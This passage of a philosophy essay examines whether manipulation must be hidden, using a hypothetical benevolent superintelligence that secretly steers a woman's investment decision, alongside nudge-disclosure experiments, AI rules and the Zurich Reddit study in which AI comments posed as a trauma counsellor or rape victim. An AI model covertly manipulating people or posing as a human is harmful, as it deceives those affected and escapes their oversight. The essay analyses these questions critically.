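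Cohen objects to the first step because some manipulation is transparent. Bělohrad accepts that victims sometimes see through a manipulator, but he thinks the important question is whether the manipulator could be "truly explicit" about what she is doing. Cohen doubts that this is the right question, and adds that influencers can sometimes announce everything and still succeed. For example, evidence increasingly suggests that a placebo can work even when the doctor tells the patient that it is one. This is an odd example of manipulation, though, since the patient knows what the pill is and chooses to take it.

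Gregory Whitfield's 2020 definition also concerns the manipulator's aim, but it requires less pretence than Bělohrad's. A manipulator intentionally tries to get someone to want or do something other than what he thinks she wants or intends, by methods that "obscure and render deniable" his intentions. Suppose a man hopes that a colleague will turn down a promotion, and keeps asking her in a kind voice how her children are coping with her hours. She may well guess his aim, but if she accuses him, he can say that he was only being friendly, and she cannot prove otherwise.

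Deniability seems to describe a good deal of office politics, but the Encyclopedia entry questions whether it describes manipulation in general, because peer pressure and nagging do not obviously depend on anyone being able to deny what they want. Applied to secret correction, Whitfield's definition fairly clearly covers both the article and the dampening. Both are attempts to get the woman to do something other than what she intends, and an influence that leaves no trace is as deniable as an influence can be. Rescuing the business falls outside the definition because it is not an attempt to change what she does. The definition applies whether or not the article is true, and whether or not the woman has good reason to be persuaded by it, so someone who thinks the truth of the article matters will find it too broad.

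### Announcing a policy and announcing each use of it

Bovens (2008), in *The Ethics of Nudge*, asks when a government may nudge its citizens. He freely calls nudges "manipulation", so he treats transparency as a condition that makes some manipulation permissible, not as a way to distinguish manipulation from other influences. But his distinction between two kinds of transparency also applies to the definitions of manipulation.

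Bovens imagines that subliminal images really do change what people want, and that a government uses them to improve a group's diet. It splices pictures of happy people eating carrots into a television programme the group watches, too briefly for anyone to notice. Thaler and Sunstein object to this because it is invisible. They would still object if the government announced that it was going to use subliminal images, since nobody could monitor how it used them. Yet a government that announces a policy of nudging also tells people only what sort of technique it will use, which Bovens calls *type interference transparency*. The difference, he says, is that people can also recognise each use of a nudge, which he calls *token interference transparency*. A student in a cafeteria can see that the carrots come before the cream puffs, but a television viewer cannot see the carrot-eaters without special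 equipment.

Complete token transparency would require something like a billboard beside the food explaining that people tend to take what comes early in the line and that the cafeteria has arranged the snacks accordingly. Bovens thinks these techniques work best when people are unaware of them, so he asks only that a watchful person be able, in principle, to identify the intention behind the arrangement and blow the whistle if the government went too far.

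Bovens's reason is political. A majority may vote for a government that nudges, but the minority who dislike being nudged need some protection, and everyone needs a check on abuse. If voters gave a government a mandate to use subliminal images, they could only hope that it would not splice in advertisements for itself before the next election. Bovens considers whether experts with equipment could keep watch on everyone's behalf, and he thinks it important that ordinary people could also choose to watch for themselves.

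One weakness in this is that an arrangement's existence can be transparent in principle while people still have to guess its aim. The manager may have put the carrots first in line out of concern for the students' health or because carrots make the cafeteria most of its money, and the line looks the same either way.

People online often know that a kind of influence is used (type transparency) but can't recognize each instance of it (token transparency). Sunstein mentions an experiment in which Facebook showed 689,003 people more positive or more negative stories to see how their moods changed. Someone could know that Facebook decides which stories appear and still not realize that a week of gloomy stories was part of an experiment.

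A superintelligence could give everyone type transparency by announcing what it does, and people could even vote to allow it. It could hardly give them token transparency in principle, because even the most watchful person could not catch something so much more capable than herself. Bovens' standard would therefore forbid a policy of secret correction even if the policy were announced and popular. But his standard exists to protect people from abuse, and the savings example rules out abuse by stipulating that the superintelligence is benevolent. His argument is a good reason not to trust an actual system with such a power, but it does not support the claim that the woman's decision was not her own.

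### Being hidden and working only because of it

Most of the definitions so far require that something be hidden. Strudler's definition and premise 1 require that the influence work *only because* it is hidden. A simple measure, offered here purely as an illustration and taken from no published work, shows how far apart these are. Let B be the percentage of people who choose an option without any influence, H the percentage who choose it under a hidden influence, and D the percentage who choose it when someone tells them about the influence. The share of the effect that depends on concealment is then:

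(H − D) / (H − B)

Suppose 40% of diners take fruit when the food is in no particular order, 60% take it when the manager quietly moves it to eye level, and 55% take it when she also puts up a sign explaining the move. The hidden arrangement adds 20 percentage points and the sign removes 5 of them, so the share of the effect that depends on concealment is a quarter. If the sign brought the figure back to 40%, the share would be 1, meaning that the arrangement works only because it is hidden. If the sign annoyed people so much that only 35% took fruit, the share would be 1.25. If it encouraged them and 65% took fruit, the share would be negative. If only 40% took fruit under the hidden arrangement, it would have had no overall effect, and the share could not be calculated.

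The manager has hidden something when there is no sign. She satisfies Ware's condition, at least for diners who do not know about the effect of eye level. But three quarters of the effect remains after disclosure, so we cannot say without qualification that the arrangement works only because it is hidden.

Group rates don't show which individuals were manipulated. Perhaps the sign puts off five of the twenty diners in every hundred whom the arrangement had won over, and doesn't affect the other fifteen. For those five, the arrangement worked only because it was hidden. Premise 1 would then imply that the manager manipulated them but not the fifteen others who took fruit from the same shelf. That sounds peculiar, but no more so than saying that one lie deceived some listeners and not others. The same figures could also arise if the sign put off ten of the twenty and persuaded five new people.

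D also depends on what the sign says. The manager might reveal only that she arranged the food on purpose, or she might add that she wants people to eat better, or explain why eye level matters. A sign about healthy eating is also an argument for it, so the fruit may stay popular because diners have a new reason to take it. D would then make the original arrangement look less dependent on concealment than it was.

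Bovens expects disclosure to weaken nudges, and experimenters have tested whether it does. One of his examples shows why the effect of disclosure is hard to predict. People buying a new car often add an expensive radio that they would never buy separately the day after. When someone points this out, they usually try to be more consistent, some by deciding against the radio and others by reasoning that if it was worth the money when they bought the car, it must be worth it the next day too.

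The measure shows that premise 1 is ambiguous. If the superintelligence announces the dampening only as it happens, the woman's enthusiasm still fades, so D will be close to H and the share close to zero. If it tells her beforehand and lets her refuse, she would presumably refuse, so D would equal B and the share would be 1. The intervention is the same in both cases, so whether it works only because it is hidden depends on whether the person who learns of it can stop it.

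A confidence trickster needs secrecy because his story won't work on anyone who knows it is made up. A burglar needs secrecy to get in, since the family would lock the door if they knew he was coming. Once inside, he can take the television even if they are watching. Flattery from a false friend resembles the confidence trick. The dampening resembles the burglary, because it needs secrecy to get past the woman's refusal but not to work after that.

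Premise 3 is true of the dampening only if "works only because it is hidden" includes cases like the burglary, but Premise 1 is most convincing about cases like the trick. If somebody slips a sedative into a man's drink to stop him from going out, the man has a serious complaint, but it's not obvious that he has been manipulated. A defender of the argument can call this manipulation, but she must then use "works only because it is hidden" in the same broad sense in both premises, and explain why secrecy that merely prevents a refusal matters in the same way as secrecy that makes a trick work.

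The article has the opposite problem. If the superintelligence told the woman it had sent her the article because it knew the state of the company's accounts, she would probably take the article more seriously. The share would then be zero or negative, and premise 1 would not cover the article in either sense.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein thinks that manipulation is usually hidden, but he denies that hiddenness can define it, because it is too hard to say what about an influence has to be disclosed. Susser and colleagues report his example of graphic health warnings on cigarette packets. The government obviously wants people to smoke less, but Sunstein asks whether it must also explain the psychological mechanisms that make the pictures effective. If it must, then almost all communication is manipulative, since advertisers, teachers and friends do not explain why their words have the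 effect they do. If it need not, then an influence can be open even though its mechanism is undisclosed, and the defender of the hidden-influence account has to explain why hidden mechanisms are sometimes objectionable.

Susser and colleagues answer that people do not need to know everything about what influences them, because they can rely on assumptions that are usually correct. An ordinary smoker can work out roughly why the warning picture is on the packet and how it is supposed to affect him. Their definition therefore counts an influence as hidden when it defeats such assumptions. For example, they say people would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings in the hope of driving smokers to drink.

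That verdict on the lobby seems correct, but the example only partly answers Sunstein. It changes the source and aim of the warnings but keeps the same pictures, diseases and disgust. The reply therefore works well for hidden sources and aims, but Sunstein asked about mechanisms. Also, a smoker who quits because he fears cancer has an excellent reason to quit, whoever paid for the warning, so he can resent the lobby without wishing he still smoked.

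Susser and colleagues' treatment of a tax campaign has the same difficulty. Minnesota told its citizens that 90% of them paid their taxes, to encourage the rest to pay. Susser and colleagues consider this plausibly manipulative, depending on how the state conveyed the information, because its purpose may have been hidden. But a citizen who receives this message can surely guess that the state wants him to pay. He is less likely to recognize how strongly he wants to do what other people do. If the campaign was manipulative, the reason is probably that this mechanism was hidden, and the reply about reliable assumptions leaves it unclear when a hidden mechanism is enough to make an influence manipulative.

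Reliable assumptions can also change. If a superintelligence announced that it corrects decisions, and people got used to the idea, a conveniently timed article would no longer go against anyone's expectations. The announcement, which was too little for Bovens, might then be enough, on Susser and colleagues' account, to stop the influence from being hidden. They could reply that people are entitled to assume that nobody is meddling, whatever they have learned to expect. That may be right, but how people ought to be treated doesn't determine what is hidden from them.

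Strudler's definition suggests a neater answer to Sunstein. An influencer must disclose whatever would stop the influence from working if the person knew it. The government may keep quiet about the psychology of disgust, because a smoker who understands it will still find the picture disgusting. The alcohol lobby's bribe must be disclosed if the public would ignore the warnings on hearing of it. This answer requires no list of facts that an influencer must reveal. Its drawback is that influences people cannot resist even when they understand them will count as open, or at least as not dependent on concealment. The dampened enthusiasm may be one of them.

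Sunstein's definition of manipulation does not require concealment. He counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it "does not sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues object that "sufficiently" is a value judgment. Sunstein allows that the police may manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. Susser and colleagues argue that if the trick is justified, it must have engaged the kidnapper's deliberation sufficiently, and so it was not manipulation. But Sunstein had already answered this objection in a note to *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*. He explains that "sufficiently" concerns how much reflection and deliberation is involved, not whether the influence is justified, so the police can be right to manipulate the kidnapper.

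That criticism therefore fails, though Sunstein's threshold is as vague as the one he objects to. Someone has to decide how much reflection is sufficient, just as someone has to decide which assumptions are reliable. Useful definitions are often vague at the edges, so this is not a decisive objection to either one. The more important disagreement is over what disclosure achieves. Sunstein holds that individual consent can justify manipulation but transparency cannot. By his standard, a superintelligence that announced the dampening would still be in the wrong if the woman had not agreed to it.

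### Imagining the disclosure

In 2024, the political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea proposed a test for manipulation that does not require actual disclosure. It builds on Dowding's earlier account of persuasion, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, excluded appeals to reasons the persuader does not accept. Under the 2024 test, someone who offers reasons is not manipulating if he considers them suitable reasons for the conclusion and intends to give relevant, truthful information without hiding anything that bears on his intentions. He may be mistaken about the facts, so a man who sincerely recommends a useless vitamin has not manipulated anyone.

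A cafeteria manager who silently rearranges the food offers no reasons, so she cannot meet this standard unless she puts up a sign. Dowding and Oprea count the rearrangement as manipulation, but they think it may be very mild. To judge how mild, we can write the honest statement she would have made, which might be that people tend to take what is at eye level and she would like them to eat well. A supermarket's statement might be that people tend to buy what is at eye level and manufacturers have paid for the space. The more embarrassed the influencer would be to make the statement, the more manipulative the influence. We can also ask whether the people affected would feel manipulated if they read it.

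This test differs from the measure of dependence on concealment, which concerns what people would do if they knew about the influence. Someone can resent an influence and still go along with it. A dieter might also approve of her husband secretly serving her slightly smaller portions, even though this would be useless if she knew about it. The test also makes manipulation depend mainly on the influencer's intentions, so an influence doesn't become innocent just because its target sees through it.

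Embarrassment is a poor guide when the influencer has no shame. It does not seem right that a fanatic should count as less manipulative because he is proud of his methods. A benevolent superintelligence could also say without embarrassment, because its motives were good, that it had dampened the woman's enthusiasm to keep her from losing her savings. She might still be horrified. With the article, probably neither would be troubled by the disclosure, since few people would mind learning that somebody had wanted them to know the truth about an investment. The test therefore distinguishes the article from the dampening only through the woman's reaction, which would have to come from something other than the superintelligence's motives.

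### Concealment in rules for AI

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses manipulation by AI under four headings: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. It defines covertness as the degree to which people are unaware of the specific ways in which a system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. This is close to Ware's condition, except that it comes in degrees. For example, a man may know that a video site is designed to keep him watching but not that it does so by showing him things that make him angry, in which case the mechanism is covert even though the aim is not.

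The European Union's AI Act, adopted the following year, makes concealment less central. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use either subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Only the subliminal techniques are hidden by definition, and they hide the existence of the influence. According to a recital to the Act, the prohibition can also cover techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 contrast manipulation with lawful persuasion, which they describe as transparent. But they describe manipulation as covert only in most cases, so they allow for open manipulation, as premise 1 does.

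The prohibition also requires the technique to have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The technique must lead her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Dampening the woman's enthusiasm may well impair her decision, whereas reading the article about the business would improve it. But if the dampening saves her money and harms nobody, it would probably be lawful under this provision.

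In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for its AI model Claude that includes a test much like the hypothetical disclosure test. According to the document, it is a warning sign of manipulation if Claude is influencing someone in a way that it would not be comfortable disclosing, or that it expects the person would be upset to discover. Either condition is enough, so a system that was comfortable disclosing its influence would still have to consider how the woman would feel. Anthropic does not offer the warning sign as a definition of manipulation. It separately instructs Claude not to use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, and those could be objectionable even when used openly.

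| Definition or rule | What is hidden | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ware | Existence or mechanism | Others besides concealment |
| Goodin | Not specified; the interference is "deceptive" | Contrary to the person's putative will |
| Strudler | Existence or mechanism | Works only because the person is unaware |
| Susser and colleagues | Existence, or whatever defeats reliable assumptions (usually source or aim) | The influencer intends the concealment |
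| Bělohrad | Aim | The manipulator projects a different aim |
| Whitfield | Aim, at least deniably | Seeks something other than what the person is thought to want |
| Bovens (on impermissible nudges) | Existence or aim of each use, even from a watchful person | None about dependence on concealment |
| Hypothetical disclosure test | Aim or mechanism | Graded by the influencer's embarrassment and the target's reaction |
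| Carroll and colleagues | Existence or mechanism, by degrees | Incentive and intent; harm considered separately |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Existence, for subliminal techniques only | Impaired decision and significant harm |
| Anthropic's constitution (warning sign) | Whatever Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing or the person upset to discover | None; a warning sign, not a definition |

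## Experiments that tell people they are being influenced

Premise 1 applies only to influences that would stop working if people knew about them. Bovens suspected that many nudges are like this. Experimenters have tested his suspicion by nudging everyone, telling only some people about the nudge, and checking whether those people behave differently from the rest.

Most of these experiments use defaults. A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, as when a pension plan enrols new staff unless they opt out.

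### A warning on a medical form

Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues reported an early test in *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015). They emailed 4,872 alumni of Carnegie Mellon University and readers of the New York Times, asking them to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a form on which people record the treatments they would want if they were dying and too ill to speak. The article gives the number who took part as 758 in one sentence and 1,027 in another. The form asked about five ways of prolonging life, including resuscitation, dialysis and a feeding tube. Some people received a form with the answers already ticked in favour of prolonging life, and others received one ticked in favour of comfort.

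Half of the participants read a warning before filling in the form. It explained what a default is, that the researchers had divided people into two groups, and which ticks each group would find, but not why defaults affect people. The other half read the same information after they had finished the form.

Among people who had not read the warning, 46.9% of answers favoured comfort when comfort was the default and 30.2% did when prolonging life was the default, a gap of 16.7 percentage points. Among people who had read it, the figures were 50.7% and 41.2%, a gap of 9.5 points. Nobody started with a blank form, so there is no baseline for the measure of dependence on concealment. If the gap between the two opposite defaults is used instead as the size of the effect, the warning removed about 43% of it ((16.7 − 9.5) / 16.7).

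Loewenstein and colleagues conclude that policymakers can disclose defaults with little loss of effect. I would not call a 43% loss little, but the estimate is uncertain. Among the people who had read the warning, the default had a statistically reliable effect on only one of the five treatments, dialysis, and on the average of all five. Besides revealing the nudge, the warning told people that others had received the opposite ticks, so nobody could take the ticks as medical advice. That may explain some of the lost effect.

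Everyone then filled in the form again, this time with nothing ticked. Although they had just learned about the default, their answers still differed by 11 points depending on which answers had been ticked the first time. Loewenstein and colleagues do not know why. People may have been too lazy to reconsider, may have wanted to look consistent, or may have thought of good reasons for the ticked answer while looking at it. In the last case, a person gives her second answer for her own reasons, but she has those reasons partly because of the ticks. It is not obvious whether this makes the decision any less her own.

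Neither the default nor the warning affected the answers to one question on the form. When asked about their overall goal, more than 75% of people in every group chose comfort over a longer life, perhaps because they had already made up their minds.

### Knowing about a default and resisting it

Steffel, Williams and Pogacar (2016), in *Ethically Deployed Defaults*, told people the intended effect of a default as well as its existence. In one of their seven experiments, they offered free hot chocolate to 210 people at a university. A sign said either that the drink came with whipped cream unless the customer asked for it plain, or the reverse. Some customers also saw a second sign that disclosed the default and its purpose. Without the second sign, 100% took cream when it was the default and 6% when it was not. With the second sign, the figures were 90% and 2%. The gap fell from 94 points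 to 88, so only about 6% of the effect depended on concealment. Few people have strong views about whipped cream, though, so the result may not hold for choices they care about more.

The other experiments involved larger choices, though most of them were imaginary. In one, 363 students decided how much personal information to share on a new social network. In another, 429 online workers decided how many extra surveys to complete for real but tiny payments. In two more, 779 and 817 people chose upgrades for an apartment whose landlord had made either the standard or the upgraded version the default. Steffel and colleagues pooled these four experiments and found that the default shifted choices by 1.29 standard deviations with disclosure and 1.16 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = .65).

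People in the first apartment experiment noticed the disclosures and acted on them. Afterwards, 95% could say which version had been the default, and those who learned that the landlord wanted them to take his premium upgrades took fewer of them, 4.88 on average instead of 6.12. But they took fewer whichever version was the default, and the default influenced them as much as before, so discounting the landlord's aim did not protect them from the method he used.

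In a later experiment with 681 people, everyone read the disclosure, and some also had to write down why they might prefer the standard or the upgraded version of each item. Making the upgrades the default led people to choose 4.39 more of them with the disclosure alone, but 2.38 more when they also wrote notes. Making people wait at least a minute before choosing, without writing anything, did not reduce the default's effect. Steffel and colleagues think that a default draws attention to the reasons in its favour and that the notes restored some balance. A final experiment with 390 people gave this explanation some support, though the change in the reasons people listed was only marginally significant.

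These results bear on the claim that a person who notices an influence regains control of her decision. The apartment hunters knew about the default and which way it was supposed to push them, but they still went along with it. Having a way to weigh the options did help. Susser and colleagues could reply that nobody had told these people how a default works on attention, so part of the influence was still hidden. That is a fair reply, but it means that a person would need to learn some psychology before the influence stopped being hidden from her.

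### Experiments with a baseline

None of these experiments included a group with no default, so they don't show what people would have chosen without one. Hendrik Bruns and four co-authors included such a group in a laboratory experiment published in 2018. They gave 498 students in Rotterdam and Hamburg €10 each and let them donate any part of it to buy and retire European carbon permits, which prevents companies from using them. One group saw an empty box. The others saw a button for donating the default amount, €8, and another for choosing a different amount. Some of them also read that the default might influence their decision, some read that its purpose was to encourage higher contributions, and some read both.

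Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023), in *Nudging*, based an online experiment on this one. Their 623 participants divided €10 between themselves and an environmental foundation, and the researchers carried out every tenth decision with real money. In the relevant groups, the default was to give away all €10. One group read, in ordinary type, that this amount had been preselected on the basis of scientific findings to maximise donations. Another group read the same disclosure in bold.

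| Experiment and disclosure | No default | Default, undisclosed | Default, disclosed | Share of effect dependent on concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 experiment: it may influence you | €1.82 | €2.95 | €3.04 | −0.08 |
| 2018 experiment: it is meant to raise donations | €1.82 | €2.95 | €2.92 | 0.03 |
| 2018 experiment: both statements | €1.82 | €2.95 | €2.85 | 0.09 |
| Schütze and colleagues: ordinary type | €4.13 | €4.27 | €4.89 | −4.4 |
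| Schütze and colleagues: bold type | €4.13 | €4.27 | €4.92 | −4.6 |

The shares for the 2018 experiment are all close to zero, which suggests that the default hardly depended on concealment. But the two groups who learned its purpose had only about 40 people each, and even the larger groups give imprecise estimates. People who read that the default might influence them gave 9 cents more than those who read nothing, with a rough 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, from 55 cents less to 73 cents more. The undisclosed default had added €1.13, so the results are compatible with disclosure having no effect, but also with it removing about half of the default's effect.

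The shares for the online experiment are absurd for a different reason. The undisclosed default raised donations by only 14 cents, which could easily be chance (p = .85), so there was no clear effect for disclosure to weaken. Dividing by such a small effect turns a modest rise in donations into a share of −4.

In the online experiment, disclosure made a difference only among the slower half of the participants. About 30% of them kept the default when they read the disclosure, compared with 13% when there was none. One would expect the opposite if defaults worked on people who are not thinking. This result is only a hint, because the researchers split each group by speed after the fact, and the disclosure may itself have changed who was slow. They also found that people who tend to resent interference became more likely to abandon the default the longer they took.

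### The pooled evidence

Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, combined results from 23 publications covering 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed behaviour slightly more than undisclosed ones, by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). The paper calls this a medium-sized effect, but most researchers would call it small.

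Disclosing a nudge may not change its effect at all. Journals are more likely to publish striking results, and Bruns and colleagues tried several corrections for this. Two moved the estimate just below zero, with intervals that included zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. When they looked only at studies that had a group with no nudge, the effects of disclosed and undisclosed nudges did not differ reliably. Some of the disclosures also asked participants to help the researchers, and people may have been responding to that request. The safest reading is that disclosure does not, on average, change the effects of the nudges tested so far by much.

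Those nudges are a narrow sample. Defaults account for 103 of the 117 effects, and nearly all the experiments took place online or in a laboratory, mostly with little or nothing at stake. The 23 publications do not include the advance-directive experiment, which found one of the clearer signs that disclosure can weaken a default.

Disclosure has weakened a few other nudges. Michaelsen (2024), in *Transparency and nudging*, reviewed the experiments one by one and found only one default with real stakes that lost some of its effect. In that study, by Gråd and colleagues, the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity fell from 62% to 50% when they learned about the default. In another experiment, a message about what other people did encouraged participants to pick a risky lottery, but it worked less well once the researchers disclosed its purpose. So some nudges depend partly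 on concealment, and nobody can yet predict which ones.

A disclosure can also push people toward the option the nudge favours. *Transparency effects on policy compliance*, an experimental study of defaults, argues that volunteering a disclosure may make someone more persuasive. Michaelsen calls a default combined with such a disclosure a "double nudge" and cites an experiment by Paunov and colleagues in which the disclosure alone seemed to affect people more than the default did. Like the cafeteria sign about healthy eating, such a disclosure can make a nudge look less dependent on concealment than it was.

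A University of Pennsylvania summary covers 87 tests of different kinds of disclosure. Disclosure made the nudge more effective in 38% of them and made no difference in 60%. Explaining how the nudge worked was the only kind of disclosure that reliably strengthened it, though according to the summary the data are too thin for firm conclusions. If this finding holds up, Sunstein's question about whether an influencer must disclose psychological mechanisms becomes somewhat less pressing, because an influence that grows stronger when people learn how it works doesn't depend on their ignorance of it.

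### What people notice

A disclosure can inform only the people who read it. According to Michaelsen, several experiments asked participants simple multiple-choice questions about the disclosure they had just seen, and only about half or fewer answered correctly. So the high scores in the apartment experiments are not typical.

It is just as common for participants to notice an influence that was not disclosed to them. In one study that Michaelsen cites, 71% of students noticed an undisclosed default, and most of them recognised it as an attempt to influence them. In two others, about a third of participants noticed an undisclosed default, and disclosure raised this only to about 60%, so the "hidden" and "disclosed" groups in such an experiment are not very different. Even if the default affected everyone equally at first and then completely stopped affecting the extra 27% of participants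 who noticed it because of the disclosure, the overall effect would fall by only about a quarter, which a small experiment could easily miss.

Anyone using this evidence against premise 1 has to be careful. If most people could see the default all along, it was never a hidden influence, so the fact that it still worked after disclosure is not evidence about hidden influences. Even a hidden default that still worked after disclosure would not be a counterexample, because premise 1 would not apply to it. The experiments do make it harder to use premise 1 against nudges in general, so a critic who thinks defaults are manipulative will usually need another reason.

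Results about defaults don't necessarily apply to every influence that people call hidden. A default makes one option easier or more prominent without telling anyone anything false, and it still does so after people know about it. A lie fails once the liar admits to it. The experiments also used the same few sentences and ticked boxes on everybody, so they don't show how well people could resist an influence that a much more capable agent had designed for one person, whether or not the agent disclosed it.

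### Placebos without deception

In *Placebos without Deception* (2010), Ted Kaptchuk and colleagues tested whether a placebo, a pill with no active ingredient, could help patients who knew what they were taking. Doctors had long assumed that a placebo could work only if the patient believed it was real medicine. The study had 80 patients with irritable bowel syndrome. One group received no treatment. The other received pills, and the researchers told them that the pills were inert, like sugar pills, and that placebos had produced real improvement in clinical studies. After three weeks, 59% of the patients taking the pills reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

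That trial had no group with a concealed placebo. Anthony Lembo, Kaptchuk and colleagues included one in a 2021 trial of 262 patients with the same condition. On a scale of symptom severity, patients with no pills improved by 52.3 points over six weeks, patients with an open placebo by 90.6, and patients who did not know whether their pills were a placebo by 100.3. Concealment therefore accounted for (100.3 − 90.6) / (100.3 − 52.3), or about 20%, of the effect, though the difference between the two placebo groups could easily be chance.

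Even the concealed group knew that a placebo was possible, so the comparison is not between honesty and outright lying. The patients also rated their own symptoms, and those who got no pills may have been disappointed. More importantly, the researchers gave an encouraging explanation with the open placebo, so they replaced the belief that the pill contained medicine with the belief that placebos work. The trials support Cohen's claim that an announced placebo can still work, but they measured how patients felt rather than what they decided.

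### Messages labelled as written by AI

AI persuasion is a different case, because the persuasion is usually in plain view and only its source is hidden. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label saying an expert AI model had written it, some saw a label saying a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far people's views moved.

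We would expect this result if people were responding to the arguments, since a good reason for paying student athletes is equally good whoever writes it. But we would also expect it if the messages worked through a trick of phrasing that readers didn't notice, because readers learned from the label who wrote the message but not how it was built to persuade them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to tell some readers about the method.

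Concealing a source is more serious when the source is part of the argument. In late 2024 and early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than a thousand AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of their opinions. The AI sometimes claimed relevant personal experience, posing for example as a trauma counsellor or a rape victim. The researchers claimed in an early draft that the AI comments changed people's minds several times as often as human comments did. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that nobody had consented to it. The researchers then decided not to publish, so their claim has not been peer reviewed.

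The study also had no group that knew it was reading AI, so it can't show how much of the effect depended on concealment. That probably varied from comment to comment. A label might not have weakened a comment whose argument any reader could check, as in the experiment with policy messages. But if a comment relied on a counsellor's years of practice, knowing that an AI wrote it would have removed the reason to believe it.

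## Manipulation that happens in the open

Open influence is often innocent. A reader who knows that an AI wrote an argument may still find it convincing simply because it is a good argument. A guilt trip is just as open, but most people would call it manipulative. Critics of the hidden-influence account collect cases like the guilt trip because, if even one of them is manipulation, manipulation does not require concealment.

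### Targets who see everything

In a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York. Her father, Mike, thinks the city is too dangerous, and over a weekend together he keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk, who quotes the case, adds that Janice may know perfectly well why Mike is making such a fuss, and that she would probably cancel even if he admitted it.

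In Barnhill's workshop draft, *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Janice plans to go to Brazil instead of New York. Mike objects because he thinks she should save her money, but he talks only about the danger. Janice might be "lucidly aware" of what he is doing, as Barnhill says, but she might also miss it, and then his aim would be hidden. In the New York version, he really is worried about her safety, so he has no hidden aim.

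Barnhill pairs the guilt trip with a story in which Janice has embezzled money from her employer. Mike tells her all weekend that she did wrong and should give the money back, and she feels guilty and returns it. He is equally open in both stories, but Barnhill counts only the guilt trip as manipulation. If she is right, something other than concealment distinguishes them, perhaps that Janice deserves to feel guilty about stealing but not about going on holiday.

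In a nastier case from Moti Gorin, a man and a woman are competing for the same promotion, and she is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and he is open about wanting her to relapse. After a stressful event she has one drink, then more. She starts missing work, and he gets the promotion.

Klenk's own example is Zaire, an advertising expert who begins to doubt her decision not to have children, even though she understands how every baby advert she sees is meant to influence her. He finds it particularly pernicious that the adverts work on someone who understands them so well. This is the weakest of the three cases, because the adverts may only have prompted her to reconsider.

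A defender might say that something is still hidden, since Janice, for instance, cannot observe how guilt works on her. But Susser and colleagues do not require people to know that much, and nearly everyone understands guilt trips at least as well as smokers understand the warning on a packet.

Klenk also borrows a wartime example from Vladimir Krstić and Chantelle Saville. Japanese propagandists promised good treatment to any African American soldier who defected. The Black soldiers knew this was a lie, and the propagandists knew they knew. They wanted white soldiers to wonder whether their Black comrades believed the promise. Distrust spread, and the army withdrew the Black units. Klenk treats this as open manipulation. But it worked only because the white soldiers did not know what the Black soldiers were thinking, so it is a poor example of manipulation with nothing hidden.

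Klenk also draws support from Allen Wood's remark that it is "more appalling than reassuring" that advertisers can manipulate people without deceiving them. Klenk argues that Wood would be misusing the word "manipulate" if manipulation had to be hidden. But Wood is talking about advertising without deception, and an influence can be hidden without deceiving anyone, as with the blue colour of the tranquillisers. So the remark doesn't show that manipulation can be open, and the guilt trip and the tempted alcoholic remain the best evidence that it can.

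### The defenders' dilemma

Susser and colleagues treat all such cases, including Robert Noggle's example of Satan tempting the fasting Christ, as they treated the tempted martini lover. If Janice cannot resist the guilt, Mike has coerced her. If she can resist it but does not, she has acted on a bad reason. Either way the decision is hers, so he has not manipulated her.

Pressure that is hard but not impossible to resist is still resistible, so a critic can't escape the dilemma by treating it as a case in between. She would do better to ask whether irresistible influence is always coercion, and whether people who give in to resistible influence have always acted on a bad reason.

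Coercion usually works through a threat, and Gorin's tempter makes none. If his colleague turns down the drink, she is no worse off. Like the martini lover, she has another acceptable option, even if she cannot bring herself to take it. Joel Rudinow described a wife who says openly that she wants her husband to stay at home and sets out to seduce him into it. Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, points out that she can be open because she is certain he will not be able to resist. Her certainty explains her openness, but it hardly makes the seduction coercive. Bělohrad, who thinks manipulation always involves deceit about intentions, grants that one disputed case may be neither coercion nor manipulation, though he doubts there is a fitting name for it.

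Small threats are a problem for the claim about bad reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation gives examples of tactics that people call manipulative, including letting a friend know that you will sulk unless she does what you want. If she gives in to keep the peace, her reason may be a good one, since an evening without sulking can be worth more to her than what she gave up. Susser and colleagues class resistible incentives, such as overtime pay, as persuasion, which they call "the paradigmatic form of respectful influence". Avoiding a sulk is also a resistible incentive, so their scheme seems to count the threat to sulk as persuasion. They could limit persuasion to arguments and offers, but then resistible threats would not fit anywhere in the scheme.

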